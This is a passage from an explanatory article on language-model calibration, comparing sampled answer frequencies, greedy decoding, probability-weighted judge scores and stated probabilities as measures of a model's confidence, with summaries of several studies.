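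The mode has no spelling errors, because each word is more likely to be spelled correctly than not. An evaluator testing whether this model can spell would get the right answer from the mode but be misled by a typical sample. The samples still accurately reflect what the model learned, which includes the mistakes of the writers it learned from as well as their knowledge of spelling. Truncation and lower temperatures help because they remove many of the errors, each of which is unlikely on its own.

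A temperature-one frequency therefore doesn't have to match the model's best judgement. Whether it does can be tested on questions with known answers.

### Do sampled frequencies track correctness?

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 answers to each question at temperature one, grouped them by meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia, hard factual questions and two sets of maths problems.

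Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence, and small models did about as well as large ones. Many post-trained models were poorly calibrated, typically overconfident. In one family built on Mistral-7B, the base model and a version trained on example answers were better calibrated than a version further trained on preferences.

Their explanation starts from the training objective. Suppose a model puts 70% on its top answer for a certain kind of question but is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss from choosing between that answer and the rest is

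−(0.6 ln 0.7 + 0.4 ln 0.3) ≈ 0.696

Lowering the 70% to 60% reduces the loss to 0.673. Pretraining should find such an easy improvement, provided the model can predict how likely it is to give each answer. The researchers prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such improvement remains, but their evidence that pretraining reaches this point is mainly experimental.

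If training rewards only correct answers and one answer is right 60% of the time, a model gets the most reward by always giving that answer. An answer that appears in 95% of a post-trained model's samples may therefore have much less than a 95% chance of being right.

Written reasoning also makes an answer's frequency a poor estimate of its chance of being correct, because the model can't predict its final answer before working it out. On grade-school maths, base models that reasoned first were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always correct, but it made up a much smaller share of the samples than that accuracy would suggest. In such cases, sampling is better for finding the right answer than for estimating the chance that it is right.

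Nakkiran and colleagues describe calibration as one way to measure how close a model's distribution is to that of its pretraining data. It can partly replace the sixth test when the corpus is secret. But it checks only how often top answers are right, averaged over many questions, so it can't show whether 30% for Chicago is accurate, and a city recommendation has no correct answer to check.

### Averaging a judge's scores

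When answers are numbers, an evaluator can average them using the model's probabilities, without drawing any samples. Many researchers use a language model as a judge to score other models' responses, usually with greedy decoding. Suppose the judge gives response A a 7 with probability 60% and an 8 with probability 40%, and gives response B a 7 with probability 60% and a 5 with probability 40%. Greedy decoding gives both responses a 7, but the probability-weighted averages are 7.4 for A and 6.2 for B.

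*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares greedy scores with average scores on pairs of responses that people had already ranked. The average agreed with people more often in 92 of 120 comparisons, which covered four judge models and several kinds of prompt. When Llama-3.1-8B scored responses one at a time without writing an explanation, its accuracy on one benchmark rose from 72.2% with greedy scores to 79.3% with averages. GPT-4o's rose from 84.0% to 88.0%.

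Much of the gain came from pairs whose greedy scores tied, which made up 35% of Llama's pairs and 17% of GPT-4o's. In about 70% of those ties, the average was higher for the better response, so the distributions contained information that the greedy score left out.

Asking the judge for a brief explanation before it gave a score narrowed its score distribution and often lowered accuracy. The researchers generated each explanation with greedy decoding, so each score reflected only one line of reasoning, much as the name at the end of GPT-3.5's answer did. Explanations did help some of the smaller judges when they compared two responses directly.

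Averaging is itself a decoding rule, and it works only for answers that lie on a scale, so it can't combine answers such as Chicago and New York.

### Which distribution is the model's view?

People who ask what a model "really thinks" may want its single best answer, the range of answers it gives, or its own estimate of the odds. These can differ even when all three are measured correctly.

Always choosing the most probable answer can be better than choosing at random. A forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 60% and has to give a one-word forecast should say "rain" every time. That forecast is right 60% of the time, while drawing it at random with the same odds is right only 52% of the time. This supports greedy decoding only when it finds the most probable answer, which it doesn't always do. In the city example, it misses New York, the most probable recommendation.

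Sampled frequencies have the advantage that the evaluator adds nothing to them. Keeling and Street argue that if a model has degrees of confidence at all, they must be in its weights and can't depend on a user's choice of temperature. The least arbitrary setting is then the one used in training, normally temperature one with no truncation. Even so, they see no established reason why the frequency of an answer should equal the model's confidence in it. The assistant may say New York 45% of the time because 45% of the recommendations it learned from did, in which case the frequency would reflect accurate knowledge of what people recommend rather than doubt about New York.

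The third candidate is the probability a model states when asked for one, which can differ greatly from the frequency of its answers, as in the airport example. Keeling and Street object that a single stated figure is a random draw. In surveys of opinion, the stated probability may still be the more useful measure. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) notes that token probabilities are usually much more concentrated than real human opinion, and uses stated distributions because they had performed better in earlier work. Studies of confidence disagree about which measure is best calibrated. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that the ranking can change with the method of comparison even when the answers stay the same.

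Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, propose judging these measures by what they predict. They gave nine models 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three fields. One field was screening for kidney disease, where the prompts asked for the probability that a patient had it, and for decisions such as whether to order a test or accept a bet. The researchers assumed that a single number z, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all the responses to a case. For each yes-or-no decision they fitted

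logit P(yes) = α + β · logit(z)

where logit(z) is ln(z/(1 − z)), and α and β depend on the prompt. They then estimated z from some of the responses and predicted the others.

For the most capable models this worked well, with predictions that put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order. A single stated probability recovered over 90% of that predictive power. Weak models' stated probabilities were much less reliable, and their responses were less consistent with one another. This is good evidence for trusting a capable model's stated probability about a yes-or-no fact, but it doesn't extend to open recommendations, where no answer is true or false.

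A tester can use sampled frequencies to estimate what users will receive, a vote over grouped samples to find the model's best answer, and a capable model's stated probability to estimate how likely a particular claim is to be true.

Even then, a model may not have a single answer. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case five separate times, then asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. An average over many runs describes the model as a whole, but the reasoning in any single run may have led to a different answer.
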